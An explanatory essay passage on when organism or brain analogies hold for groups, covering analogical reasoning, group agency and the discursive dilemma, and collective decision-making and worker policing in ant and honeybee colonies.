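# Organism and brain analogies for societies, cities and the planet, and what they show about collective agency

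## What an organism analogy claims and how to test it

An organism analogy compares a group or system to a living body, and people use the comparison to infer further features of the group. Writers have drawn it for insect colonies, states, cities, markets and the whole Earth, and recently for groups of AI agents (running instances of an AI model that each pursue a task over many steps using tools). Some versions use a brain instead of a body. *Human societal development* recounts that the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer based much of his sociology on the idea that society is an organism. The cell biologist Rudolf Virchow instead compared the body to a society. In an 1859 essay quoted in Oxford University Press' *Organisms as societies* (2018), he described the body as a "cell state" with its own officials and underlings.

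Most of these comparisons raise the question of when, if ever, a group of separate beings has collective agency, meaning that it acts as one thing with aims of its own. A colony or a parliament may resemble a body in many other ways and still lack such agency, so we need to ask how much a resemblance can prove.

### Arguments from analogy

In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as one system of relations that holds across two sets of things, whether or not the things themselves look alike. An argument from analogy starts with known similarities between a familiar case (the source) and a less familiar one (the target). It then infers that the target plausibly, though never certainly, shares some further feature of the source or has a similar one.

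In 1966, the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy as a table with two columns, one for the source and one for the target. The entries fall into three groups, whose names go back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy contains the known likenesses, and the negative analogy contains the known differences. The neutral analogy contains the features of the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. An argument from analogy picks one of these neutral features and infers that the target has a counterpart to it.

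The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes an analogy that led to a correct prediction. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds that were chemically similar to morphine as remedies for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally humans showed that it was an effective painkiller.

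An analogy with sound misled some nineteenth-century physicists who studied light. Atoms emit and absorb light only at particular frequencies, much as a tuning fork sounds only at its own pitch, so for many years these physicists searched the spectral lines for the frequency patterns of a vibrating fork. The similarity was real, but atoms do not produce their lines by vibrating as forks do, and quantum theory eventually provided an entirely different explanation.

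Counting similarities would not have distinguished these two cases. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent lines to do so. Hesse therefore set conditions for a good analogical argument: the source and the target must share observable similarities, the links between features within the source must be causal, and there must be no known difference in the properties essential to the source. The old picture of heat as a fluid failed the last condition once physicists found that the quantity of heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

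Hesse's conditions are somewhat too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin noted twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points. What counts as "essential" also depends on what someone wants to infer. Paul Bartha's later account keeps the sound part of Hesse's idea. Someone arguing by analogy must first explain how the known similarities are connected, in the source, to the feature they want to infer, and then check whether the target lacks anything that connection depends on. Only a difference of that kind counts as a disanalogy here, because other differences, however large, don't block the inference.

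It makes little sense to ask whether "the" organism analogy is a good one, because the inferences drawn from it depend on different similarities and have to be judged separately. In a human body, reproduction is confined to the egg and sperm cells, but we can't infer from this that citizens will, or should, subordinate themselves to the state in the same way. The arrangement in the body depends on the cells having nearly identical genes, which citizens don't have. The inference that a large city needs branching supply lines because a large body needs branching blood vessels doesn't depend on shared genes, so it has to be judged on other grounds.

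### Four claims in one sentence

"Society is an organism" runs together at least four claims:

1. Its parts show functional coordination: they adjust to one another so that the whole does something useful or stable, with or without a shared aim.
2. It is a unit of selection: it varies, reproduces and inherits as a whole, so that natural selection can adapt it as a whole.
3. It is a group agent: it forms its own beliefs and aims, keeps them reasonably consistent and acts on them.
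4. It has experiences: there is something that it is like to be that society.

Partners can coordinate without forming a unit of selection. An insect visiting a flower for nectar carries pollen to the next plant as a by-product, which benefits both, but the plant and the insect leave no joint offspring. In *Problems of multi-species organisms*, the evolutionary biologists Queller and Strassmann (2016) class the pair as a partnership that is not an organism, because the partners do not pass into the next generation together and nothing controls the conflict between them.

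Being a unit of selection does not entail agency either. A redwood is a group of cells that reproduces as a whole and has inherited adaptations, but few people would say it has beliefs. Someone with a broad notion of belief might, perhaps because the tree grows towards the light, but that conclusion would not follow from the fact that redwoods vary, reproduce and inherit traits.

The step from agency to experience fails for a similar reason. A group counts as an agent because its states register facts and steer action, but showing that they do this does not show that anything feels them. Whether groups do have experiences is a separate dispute. The claims also cannot be ranked so that each higher one presupposes those below it, since a court of three judges may well be a group agent even though courts do not reproduce.

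Even when selection acts on groups, the groups may not have adaptations of their own. Biologists justify describing an individual animal as "designed" for reproductive success by a formal link between selection and optimisation. Twyman and Gardner (2026) recall that Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen proved in 2009 that the same link holds for groups in certain cases where there is no selection within the group. The proof does not justify describing a group as designed while its members still compete with one another to reproduce. It also assumes that members are interchangeable, so it does not cover colonies divided into queens and workers. Biologists most often use the word "superorganism" for such colonies, meaning a group whose parts cooperate so fully, with so little conflict, that the group itself functions as an organism.

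### How cells became bodies

Groups have become individuals several times in evolution. In what biologists call an evolutionary transition in individuality, units that once lived and reproduced independently become parts of a larger unit that lives and reproduces as a whole. Primitive replicating molecules came together in cells, and some cells later came together in bodies.

The step from cells to bodies probably began when a cell divided and the daughter cells stayed together, forming a clone. Sister cells in a clone carry the same genes, so a gene that makes a cell stop dividing and feed its sisters can spread if the sisters gain more offspring than the helper loses. Selection can therefore produce skin or muscle cells that leave no descendants in the next generation. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* concludes that conflict was absent at this stage because the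 evolutionary interests of clonal cells coincide completely. Conflict arose later because mutations make the cells of a body differ, and a mutant line can multiply at the body's expense, as in cancer. A life cycle that returns to a single cell in each generation limits the damage because every new body starts as a clone.

Queller and Strassmann call transitions among kin "fraternal" and those among unrelated partners, which may belong to different species, "egalitarian". The mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. A mitochondrion has no relatives in the host's family line that it could gain by helping, so it must keep reproducing itself if its own line is to persist. It is aligned with its host because both enter the next generation by the same route. Mitochondria usually pass through only one parent, in the egg, and leave no descendants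 unless the host reproduces. Partnerships that benefit both sides are common in nature, but those that produce a single organism are much rarer.

The marine isopod *Cymothoa exigua*, a small crustacean, damages the tongue of a fish until it withers, then fastens itself to the stump and sits where the tongue was. Biologists once proposed that it works as a replacement tongue. But fish and isopod reproduce separately, and many fish never acquire an isopod while others lose theirs as they grow, so the isopod benefits little from the fish's long-term health. Queller and Strassmann cite studies that found tissue damage, anaemia and stunted growth in the hosts, and they class the isopod as a parasite. Many organism analogies for societies match parts to organs, and the isopod is a good reason to distrust that method, because a part can take an organ's place without serving the body.

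### Cooperation and conflict as separate scales

Instead of matching organs, one can look at how far a group's parts cooperate. Queller and Strassmann (2009), in *Beyond society*, took near-unanimous cooperation as the defining trait of organisms. They argued that every organism began as a group of simpler units and became an organism when those units came to cooperate extensively with hardly any conflict. They measured cooperation and conflict on separate axes because, as Strassmann explained in Rice University's announcement, *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), the opposite of high cooperation is the absence of cooperation, not conflict. The two axes yield four kinds of group.

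| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Much cooperation | Organisms | Societies |
| Little cooperation | Simple groups | Competitors |

Mice, whales and redwoods, treated as groups of cells, fall in the organism corner, where cooperation is high and conflict is low. So does the Portuguese man-of-war, a floating colony of polyps with specialised tasks, and so, on their view, does a honeybee colony. A city does not, because its inhabitants both cooperate and quarrel a great deal. Lions and gazelles are in the opposite corner.

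Conflict here means actual conflict, since parts may stand to gain from competing and still be unable to do so. Two variants of a gene at the same place on a pair of chromosomes are rivals for a place in the next generation, but the cell division that produces eggs and sperm normally gives each an even chance, so neither can gain much at the other's expense. A group can therefore reach the organism corner through shared interests or through rules that hold rivals in check.

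Under this proposal, an organism can lack many of the traits that people associate with bodies. *Beyond society* lists physical contiguity, high relatedness, development from a single cell and membership in one species among them. This answers some objections to organism analogies, such as that a society's members move about separately, but it also weakens some arguments for them. Integration alone, for example, is little evidence that something is an organism. The malaria parasite interacts with its host's physiology in countless ways, yet each is adapted to thwart the other.

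Neither of the two scales has an agreed unit, so placing a group on them takes judgement. *Contextual organismality* objects that a single point on the graph treats the group as static, when ecological conditions can strengthen its unity or dissolve it. That objection seems right, especially for human institutions, which may hold together in good years and break up in bad ones. The scales still seem worth keeping, but a group's position on them should be given for a stated time and stated conditions.

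Not all biologists accept this definition of an organism, or think biology needs a single one. The historians Scott Lidgard and Lynn Nyhart reviewed two centuries of literature and found twenty-three criteria for being an individual or an organism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals*. The most common criterion was the integration of the parts, and by that measure a coral reef might be a better organism than the polyps that build it. Some philosophers would drop organisms from the list of basic biological things. John Dupré, by contrast, argues that a lichen, which consists of a fungus and a photosynthesising partner, can count as one individual, two or three, depending on one's purposes. Strassmann herself told the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, an institute for advanced study, that "there's no reasonable definition as to what an organism is".

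The dispute over the definition of "organism" matters less for analogies than it may seem. Queller and Strassmann note that their arguments do not depend on the word, and an inference about a society can likewise start from a stated level of cooperation or conflict without using it. The problem arises when someone switches definitions partway through an argument. For example, they might show that a reef or an economy is an organism in the sense of being integrated, recall that organisms are adapted to survive and reproduce, and conclude that the reef or economy is adapted too. This does not follow, because the organisms known to be adapted are organisms in a different sense.

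### When a group is an agent

Agency needs its own test, because something can have little internal conflict without being an agent, as the redwood showed. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed one in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises it as three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. An agent has states that represent how things are (beliefs), states that motivate it (desires or preferences), and a capacity to process both and act on them. A trade union could meet these conditions. Its official view might be that an employer can afford higher pay, its declared aim might be to get higher pay, and its committees might act on both by calling a strike. List and Pettit count companies, political parties, churches and universities among the possible cases. Pettit (2023) distinguished five elements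 of group agency, including the members' acquiescence, an authorised voice and a capacity for commitment. These fit organisations of people much better than they would fit a swarm.

If a group forms its beliefs by letting its members vote, those beliefs can be inconsistent even when every member is perfectly rational. Suppose a court must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable (*r*) if and only if there was a valid contract (*p*) and the defendant broke it (*q*), or *r* ↔ (*p* ∧ *q*). Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) set out the votes of three judges as follows.

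| | Valid contract (*p*) | Breach (*q*) | Liable (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly to what he or she believes. But separate majorities hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it and that the defendant is not liable. Together, these conclusions contradict the law that all three judges accept. Legal scholars call this case the doctrinal paradox, and the general problem is called the discursive dilemma.

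List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond simple majority voting to a whole class of procedures for combining judgements on connected propositions. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent group view if it accepts any set of individually consistent views, treats all members alike, and settles every proposition by the same rule, looking only at the votes on that proposition. To guarantee consistency, a group must therefore drop one of these conditions or leave some propositions undecided.

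Under a premise-based procedure, the court votes on *p* and *q* and derives the verdict from the results. It finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges believe the opposite. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the court votes only on *r* and finds the defendant not liable, but it has no collective view of the contract or the breach to give as its reason. The court could also vote on the three propositions in sequence and let earlier decisions bind later ones. If it votes on the contract first and liability second, it has to conclude that there was no breach, against the votes of Judges 1 and 3. In this example, the court finds the defendant liable if it considers liability last and not liable in any other order, so the person who sets the order determines the verdict.

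A higher threshold also prevents the contradiction. Suppose the court adopts a view only if more than two thirds of its members hold it. To contradict itself, it would have to adopt *p*, *q* and not-*r*. Fewer than a third of the members would then reject each of these, so those who reject at least one would be fewer than the whole court. Some member would therefore have to accept all three, which no consistent judge does. The drawback is that the court may reach no view. With three judges the rule requires unanimity, and this court would not reach a view on any of the questions.

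The premise-based court is the more interesting case for collective agency because its view on liability differs from that of most of its members, and it reached that view by keeping its own judgements consistent. This gives "the group's own view" a fairly modest meaning, since the verdict still depends entirely on how three people voted and on a rule for combining their votes, with no additional mind involved. But a system whose parts merely interact, with nothing that detects or repairs such contradictions, has a much weaker claim to be an agent, however lifelike its behaviour.

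### The four questions

Four questions, then, apply to any comparison of a group with a body or a brain, whether the group consists of ants, citizens, companies or AI agents:

1. What mechanism do the two things share? A likeness supports an inference only if the connection behind it in the body or brain could also hold in the group.
2. What causes the parts to cooperate? It may be shared genes, a shared route into the next generation, rules, payment or design, and cooperation can be expected to last only as long as its cause does.
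3. How much conflict remains, and what holds it down?
4. Is the group an agent? It needs beliefs and aims of its own, some means of keeping them consistent, and the capacity to act on them.

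## Insect colonies as organisms

Biologists have taken the organism analogy more literally for insect colonies than for any other kind of group. A typical ant colony has one or a few queens that lay eggs, a large number of mostly sterile female workers, and, for part of the year, winged young queens and males that fly off to mate. In a 1910 lecture, published the next year as *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler claimed that the colony is a "true organism" and does not merely resemble one.

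Wheeler defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities that obtains food, produces offspring, and protects itself and its offspring from disturbance. An ant colony does all three. It also has a size typical of its species and resists fusing with other colonies. An animal's body consists of a germ line, the cells that can give rise to offspring, and a soma, the remaining cells, which die with the animal. Wheeler's main structural parallel matched the queen and the winged young to the germ line and the workers to the soma. A newly mated queen resembles a fertilised egg because she gives rise both to the workers and to the next generation of queens and males.

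Colonies can also repair themselves to some extent. If a young colony loses all its workers, a queen with enough stored fat will rear a new brood. If a colony loses its queen, a worker often develops ovaries and begins to lay, although she cannot mate and so cannot produce new workers or queens. Repair sometimes fails. A beetle that lives in the nests of one slave-making ant species eats so many larvae that the colony runs short of workers. The ants respond by trying to turn the surviving queen larvae into workers, but they start too late and produce a useless form between queen and worker.

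Some of Wheeler's other comparisons prove very little. He likened the colony to a giant single-celled creature, with the nest as its shell, the queen as its nucleus and the columns of foraging ants as its extending arms, but no prediction about ants follows from this comparison. His evidence from parasites is more interesting. In some species a young queen enters the nest of another species, whose own queen is then killed, and the workers raise the intruder's eggs. Wheeler described the result as the germ line of one species joined to the soma of another, much like a grafted plant. He took this as support for his claim that the colony is an organism, but it also counts against that claim, because it shows that workers can end up serving a queen with whom they share no recent ancestry, which almost never happens to the cells of an animal's body.

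Wheeler thought nobody was in charge of the colony. Aristotle had supposed that a bee colony has a ruler, and the playwright Maurice Maeterlinck had written of a "spirit of the hive". The embryologist Hans Driesch had proposed that a non-physical agency, the entelechy, directs living things. Wheeler considered the entelechy useless for explaining either ants or embryos, but he could not himself explain how thousands of insects coordinate without direction.

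### Decline and revival

In *The Superorganism Revisited*, Wenseleers (2009) credits Wheeler with first describing insect colonies as "superorganisms", though Wheeler's usual phrase in the lecture was "colonial organism". The idea lost favour later in the century. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how selection can favour helping relatives who carry copies of the helper's genes, and in 1966 the American biologist George Williams argued that biologists should not credit groups with adaptations when selection among individuals could explain the same facts. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers found that workers often manipulate reproduction in their own favour, frequently at the colony's expense. The geneticist Ross Crozier concluded in 1989 that the colony "dissolves into a welter of conflicting cooperative and competitive activities".

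In the same year the biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober published *Reviving the Superorganism*. They thought that critics were holding groups to a standard that bodies would also fail. A body is itself a population of genes, and some genes spread at its expense, for example by getting into more than half of the sperm. Biologists still call the body an organism because most selection takes place between bodies and little within them. Wilson and Sober wanted to apply the same test to groups, so that a group is an organism to the extent that selection acts between groups and not among the members of each. The answer can differ from one trait to another. A colony might be much like an organism in how it builds its nest, because all its members gain from a good one, and much less like one in how it decides whose eggs to raise.

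This revival led to a dispute over how to explain the evolution of insect societies. In their 2009 book *The Superorganism*, the ant specialists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson presented selection among groups as a better framework than selection for helping kin. Wenseleers replied that both frameworks are mathematically valid, but that nearly all the major insights of the previous fifty years had come from thinking about kin. He also objected that the book said almost nothing about how colonies suppress conflict, which they must do to be units at all. The second objection matters more for the organism analogy, which depends on low conflict under either framework.

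### Coordination through trails

Research on behaviour has answered much of the question Wheeler left open. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who was studying how termites build, coined the word "stigmergy" for coordination through traces left in a shared environment. A termite that finds a partly built pillar adds to it, and the larger pillar prompts other termites to add more.

Ants do something similar with scent trails. Around 1990 Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and their colleagues in Brussels connected a nest of Argentine ants to a food source by a bridge with two branches. Each ant left scent as it walked, and ants arriving at the fork tended to take the branch with more scent. If *A* and *B* ants have already used the two branches, the researchers' model gives the chance that the next ant takes the first branch as

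P(first branch) = (*k* + *A*)² / [(*k* + *A*)² + (*k* + *B*)²]

where *k*, which they put at about 20, sets how much traffic it takes before the scent matters. With 30 earlier ants on one branch and 10 on the other, the next ant takes the busier branch with a probability of about 0.74. Small accidental leads therefore grow, and even when the branches were equally long the traffic usually ended up on one of them. When one branch was shorter, ants using it returned sooner and so reinforced it sooner, and most of the traffic went that way.

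No ant needs to compare the lengths of the two branches. But when the researchers added the short branch only after a trail had formed on the long one, the Argentine ants mostly kept to the long branch. The trail served as a sort of memory for the colony, which had no good way to correct it.

### How honeybees choose a nest

Honeybees face a harder problem when a colony divides in spring. Several thousand workers leave the hive with their old queen and hang in a cluster nearby, while several hundred of the oldest bees, the scouts, search for cavities. A scout that finds a promising site returns and does a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster, repeating a figure whose direction and length indicate where to fly. Scouts dance longer and more vigorously for better sites. Other scouts that follow the dance may inspect the site and then dance for it too. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence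 Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* notes that most bees in the colony never visit any site and most of the others visit only one, so hardly any bee can compare sites.

A scout also dances fewer circuits after each trip to the site and eventually stops, even if no other bee opposes her. If a good site earns 90 circuits on the first return and a mediocre one earns 30, and both fall by 15 with each trip, the scout for the good site performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits, and the scout for the mediocre site performs 30 + 15 = 45. A threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in total advertising. Early support for a poor site also fades unless new scouts renew it, so the swarm can escape the trap that caught the Argentine ants.

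The choice is complete when a quorum of scouts supports one site. The scouts then make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles, and the swarm takes off.

The American biologist Thomas Seeley and five colleagues (2011) found that scouts also try to stop one another's dances. A bee gives a "stop signal" by butting her head against a dancer while vibrating at about 350 hertz, usually for less than a quarter of a second. One signal has little immediate effect, but several make the dancer more likely to quit. The researchers recorded 109 dances on three swarms, and the 525 stop signals in them came disproportionately near the end of a dance, even when the dance was long. This suggests that the signals helped to end the dances, since otherwise long dances should have attracted plenty of signals midway through.

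For the main experiment, they took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nesting cavities and offered each swarm two identical nest boxes. They painted scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other. While the choice was still open, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own, a much greater imbalance than expected by chance from the numbers of marked scouts. After piping began, dancers received similar numbers from both groups, 185 from scouts of the other colour and 210 from scouts of their own. By then, stopping every dance was useful because it kept the scouts on the cluster for the flight.

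Two further swarms had only one box to consider. During the decision phase, 26% of 38 dancers in those swarms received stop signals, compared with 66% of 74 dancers in the swarms with two boxes. This difference is expected if the signals mainly serve competition between sites. The evidence is good but comes from only four swarms. Seeley and colleagues did not block the signals to see whether a swarm would then fail to choose, so their claim that stop signals prevent deadlock rests on a model.

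### The equations for two sites

Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, give the model for any number of sites. For two sites, let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the shares of scouts committed to each, and let *u* be the share still uncommitted. Then

d*x*₁/d*t* = γ₁*u* − α₁*x*₁ + ρ₁*u**x*₁ − σ₂*x*₂*x*₁

d*x*₂/d*t* = γ₂*u* − α₂*x*₂ + ρ₂*u**x*₂ − σ₁*x*₁*x*₂

*u* = 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂

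The four terms on the right of each equation represent the processes that can change a site's support. Uncommitted scouts discover the site by themselves at rate γ, and committed scouts abandon it at rate α. Dancers recruit uncommitted scouts at rate ρ, and because recruitment requires the two to meet, this term multiplies their shares. Scouts from the rival site deliver stop signals at rate σ, and a bee that receives enough of them becomes uncommitted again.

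Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, worked out what happens when the two sites have the same value *v*. In their version discovery and recruitment both happen at rate *v*, abandonment happens at rate 1/*v*, and σ is the same for both camps. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(*x*₁ − *x*₂)/d*t* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)(*v**u* − 1/*v*)

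The stop signals have dropped out, since each camp loses the same number of scouts to them. A small lead nevertheless grows only if *u* is greater than 1/*v*², that is, if enough scouts are uncommitted. Stop signals help by returning scouts to that pool, from which the slightly larger camp then recruits faster. Below a critical signalling rate the two camps stay equal, and above it one of them wins. For *v* greater than 1, the critical rate is

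σ* = 4*v*³ / (*v*² − 1)²

This is about 3.6 when *v* = 2 and about 0.9 when *v* = 5, so a fixed rate of signalling may break a tie between two good sites but not between two poor ones. A swarm that has found only poor sites benefits from keeping some scouts free to find a better one, while a swarm with two excellent sites wastes time by hesitating. If nothing better turns up, increasing the signalling rate would eventually force a choice before the bees use up the honey they carried.

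Scouts' stop signals help break a tie between equal sites partly because scouts direct them at bees dancing for the other site. When Seeley and colleagues modelled bees that signalled to every dancer they met, the tie persisted, because the larger group stopped more of its own dancers and so lost its lead.

### Swarms and primate brains

Neuroscientists use similar equations for simple choices. In a common experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and reports their overall direction with an eye movement. Separate populations of neurons build up activity for each direction, and the monkey moves its eyes when one population reaches a threshold. In a model by Marius Usher and James McClelland, leaving out random noise, the activity *y*₁ of one population follows

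d*y*₁/d*t* = *I*₁ − *k**y*₁ − *w**y*₂

where *I*₁ is the incoming evidence, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, and *w* is the strength of inhibition from the rival population. Evidence corresponds to the discovery of a site, leakage to scouts giving up, and inhibition to stop signals.

This analogy led to a successful prediction. Seeley and colleagues looked for inhibition between groups of scouts because it is important in models of the brain, and they found it. In Hesse's terms, they showed that a feature of the neutral analogy had a counterpart. The inference was reasonable because it depended on how competing populations reach a single choice, which neither wings nor nerve fibres affect.

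The correspondence has limits. A silenced scout can switch to the other option, whereas a neuron that responds to leftward motion doesn't start responding to rightward motion when a rival neuron inhibits it. Scouts also recruit from a limited pool, which the simple neural equation doesn't account for. The similarity therefore supports inferences about the dynamics of a swarm's choice but gives no reason to expect that swarms have memories, emotions or experience.

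Reina and colleagues used the model to predict that swarms obey some of the laws that psychologists have found in human perception. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference between two stimuli that someone can reliably detect is a constant fraction of their average strength. If a swarm needs a quality gap of 1 to choose correctly between sites averaging 10, it should need a gap of about 2 when the sites average 20. The model also predicts that swarms decide more slowly when there are more sites and faster when the sites are better. Nobody had tested these predictions on honeybees when the paper appeared, and an earlier study of house-hunting rock ants had failed to find Weber's law. The researchers suggested that rock ants can manage with a looser mechanism because a colony that splits between two nests can reunite later.

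A swarm is arguably a group agent, at least while it is choosing a nest. The distribution of scouts represents the available sites, the bees' responses favour some sites over others, and the swarm flies to the one it has chosen. Stop signals remove a kind of inconsistency, since a swarm committed to two sites could not act on both. But the swarm settles one question at a time and does not make linked judgements as a court does. Those who think an agent must revise many beliefs in light of one another can therefore reasonably doubt that a swarm qualifies.

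### Do colonies choose better than single ants?

One way to test whether a chooser has stable preferences is to add an option that it should ignore. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should still prefer tea when the café also offers stale coffee. People often fail such tests, and so do many other animals. In 2011, Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt ran a version with *Temnothorax* ants, which prefer dark nests with narrow entrances. They offered a darker nest with a wider entrance and a brighter nest with a narrower one, so neither was clearly better. They then added a decoy that was plainly worse than one of the two. Single ants shifted their preference between the original nests depending on which decoy was present, but whole colonies did not.

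In 2012, Sasaki and Pratt tested whether colonies also cope better than single ants with a larger number of options. They offered single ants and colonies either two nests or eight, half of them good and half poor. Single ants chose a poor nest much more often when there were eight, while colonies did about equally well with either number. A lone ant had to visit and compare many nests, whereas an ant in a colony typically inspected only a few.

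*Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* reports a later experiment in which single ants took longer to choose with two nests available than with one, while colonies were faster with two. A single ant needs time to compare the nests, but a colony's separate scouts can assess them in parallel, and the colony chooses the first nest to gather enough support. For example, if each nest were accepted independently, with a constant chance of acceptance at every moment and an average wait of ten hours, the first acceptance would come after five hours on average.

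A colony can choose a good nest even when its scouts have different standards. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes work by O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues, who observed that workers differ in how readily they accept a nest. Their simulation showed that such a colony can choose well without any worker comparing sites, because a better nest meets more workers' thresholds and so gains recruiters faster.

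Colonies don't always choose better than single ants. In 2013, Sasaki and colleagues tested how well ants chose the darker of two nests, and varied the difference in brightness. Colonies did better than single ants when the difference was small, but worse when it was large. Recruitment combines many weak judgements, which helps when the choice is hard. When the choice is easy, recruitment can amplify an early mistake that a single ant would have corrected by looking at both nests.

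At the end of 2024, Tabea Dreyer and colleagues published *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*. They gave ants and people the same puzzle, built at different scales. The carriers had to move a T-shaped load through two narrow slits, and it would fit only if they turned it between the slits. The researchers tested longhorn crazy ants alone and in groups of about 7 and about 80, and people alone and in groups of 6 to 9 and of 26. In some of the human trials, the participants could not speak or gesture and wore masks and sunglasses.

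The ants performed better in larger groups. When the load hit an obstacle, many ants pulling in roughly the same direction kept it moving along the wall. This let the group hold a direction that no single ant could maintain and try more of the possible routes. People did better than ants on average because they understood the shape of the puzzle, but they did not improve in groups. Groups of people who could not communicate did worse than individuals and tended to try the most obvious move, which was easy to agree on but led to a dead end. Adding members helped the simpler participants more, so a colony's performance is poor evidence of how a large group of people would do.

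### Why workers raise the queen's sons

In all these experiments, the members of a colony gained from the same outcome. A scout has no nest of her own to promote, and she suffers if the swarm picks a bad one. Their interests can differ over reproduction, because workers in many species can lay eggs. In ants, bees and wasps, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males, so a worker that never mates can still have sons.

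A worker's incentive to raise sons instead of brothers depends on how closely she is related to each. Each of her genes has a one-half chance of being passed to a son, so she is related to him by 0.5. A brother has no father, so only the genes she got from her mother count towards her relatedness to him. Those are half of her genes, and he has a one-half chance of carrying a copy of each, so she is related to him by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

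Her relatedness to a nephew depends on how many males her mother mated with. Sisters with the same father share all the genes they got from him, because a male has only one set, and on average half of those they got from their mother. Their relatedness is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Sisters with different fathers share only through their mother and are related by 0.25. A sister passes half her genes to each son, so the corresponding figures for nephews are 0.375 and 0.125. If the queen mated with *n* males who each fathered an equal share of the workers, two workers have the same father with probability 1/*n*. The average relatedness to another worker's son is

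(1/*n*) × 0.375 + (1 − 1/*n*) × 0.125 = 0.125 + 0.25/*n*

| Queen's mates (*n*) | Own son | Queen's son (brother) | Another worker's son (nephew, average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If the queen mates with one male, a worker is more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's. If the queen mates with two, the worker is equally related to both, and with more than two she is more closely related to the queen's sons. Selection can then favour worker policing, in which workers eat one another's eggs and spare the queen's. A worker's relatedness to her own sons doesn't depend on how many males the queen mates with, so she would still gain most from raising them. But because other workers eat her eggs, she gains little by laying them.

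Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, and their workers do police each other's egg-laying. In 1989, Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher placed male eggs laid by workers and by queens in honeybee colonies and found that workers removed the worker-laid eggs much faster. Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7% of the male eggs in a colony with a queen, yet only about 0.1% of the adult males are workers' sons. Some researchers suggested that the bees were only removing eggs that would not have hatched, but Wenseleers considers that explanation convincingly disproved.

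The calculation leaves out the work that workers neglect when they lay eggs. If this neglect means the colony raises fewer young, natural selection can favour policing even when the queen has mated only once. The calculation also leaves out the queen's presence, on which policing depends. When a honeybee colony loses its queen and cannot replace her, many workers begin to lay, policing breaks down, and the colony raises a last batch of males before it dies out.

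Policing also does not settle every conflict. If the queen has mated once, her workers are three times as closely related to their sisters as to their brothers, while she is equally related to her sons and daughters. Workers therefore gain from raising more young queens than is best for their mother. In the stingless bee *Melipona*, many more female larvae develop into queens than the colony can use, probably because each larva does better as a queen than as a worker. The workers kill most of the surplus queens.

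These colonies cohere for a different reason from the clonal cells of a body. Honeybee workers whose mother mated with ten males have an average relatedness of only 0.3. Multiple mating lowers their relatedness but also reduces actual conflict over who produces the males. High relatedness probably mattered more at the start, since comparative work by William Hughes and colleagues in 2008 indicates that sterile workers first evolved in lineages whose queens mated once. Among modern workers, restraint seems to owe a good deal to enforcement. Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared nine wasp species and the honeybee in 2006 and found that fewer workers try to lay where policing removes more of their eggs.

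### Which likenesses count

In 2009 Andrew Hamilton, Nathan Smith and Matthew Haber objected that comparing colonies with organisms explains little unless a theory specifies which similarities matter. This is a fair criticism of much of Wheeler's lecture. He treated the nest as a shell, a founding queen as an egg and the splitting of a colony as budding, but gave no reason why any of these similarities should matter more than the others.

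Selection and policing help explain which resemblances between a colony and an organism matter. The division between queens and workers matters because it largely determines who leaves descendants. If workers can pass on their genes only through the queen's offspring, selection favours workers that make the colony succeed, much as it favours muscle cells that keep an animal alive. Policing matters because it prevents most reproduction by the workers themselves. The nest's resemblance to a shell can be set aside because the nest's shape has no such effect on whose interests the workers serve.

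The same theory predicts where the analogy should weaken. Bumblebee queens usually mate once, and towards the end of the season workers in many colonies lay eggs, eat the queen's eggs and sometimes attack her. A bumblebee colony at that stage has moved out of Queller and Strassmann's organism corner, while a honeybee colony with a healthy queen remains close to it. The two colonies would have scored about the same on Wheeler's list of similarities.

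## Human societies as bodies

Most citizens of a state are unrelated, and nearly all can have children, so the theory that explains the unity of insect colonies does not apply to them. People have nevertheless compared states to bodies for more than two thousand years and have drawn opposite political conclusions from the comparison.

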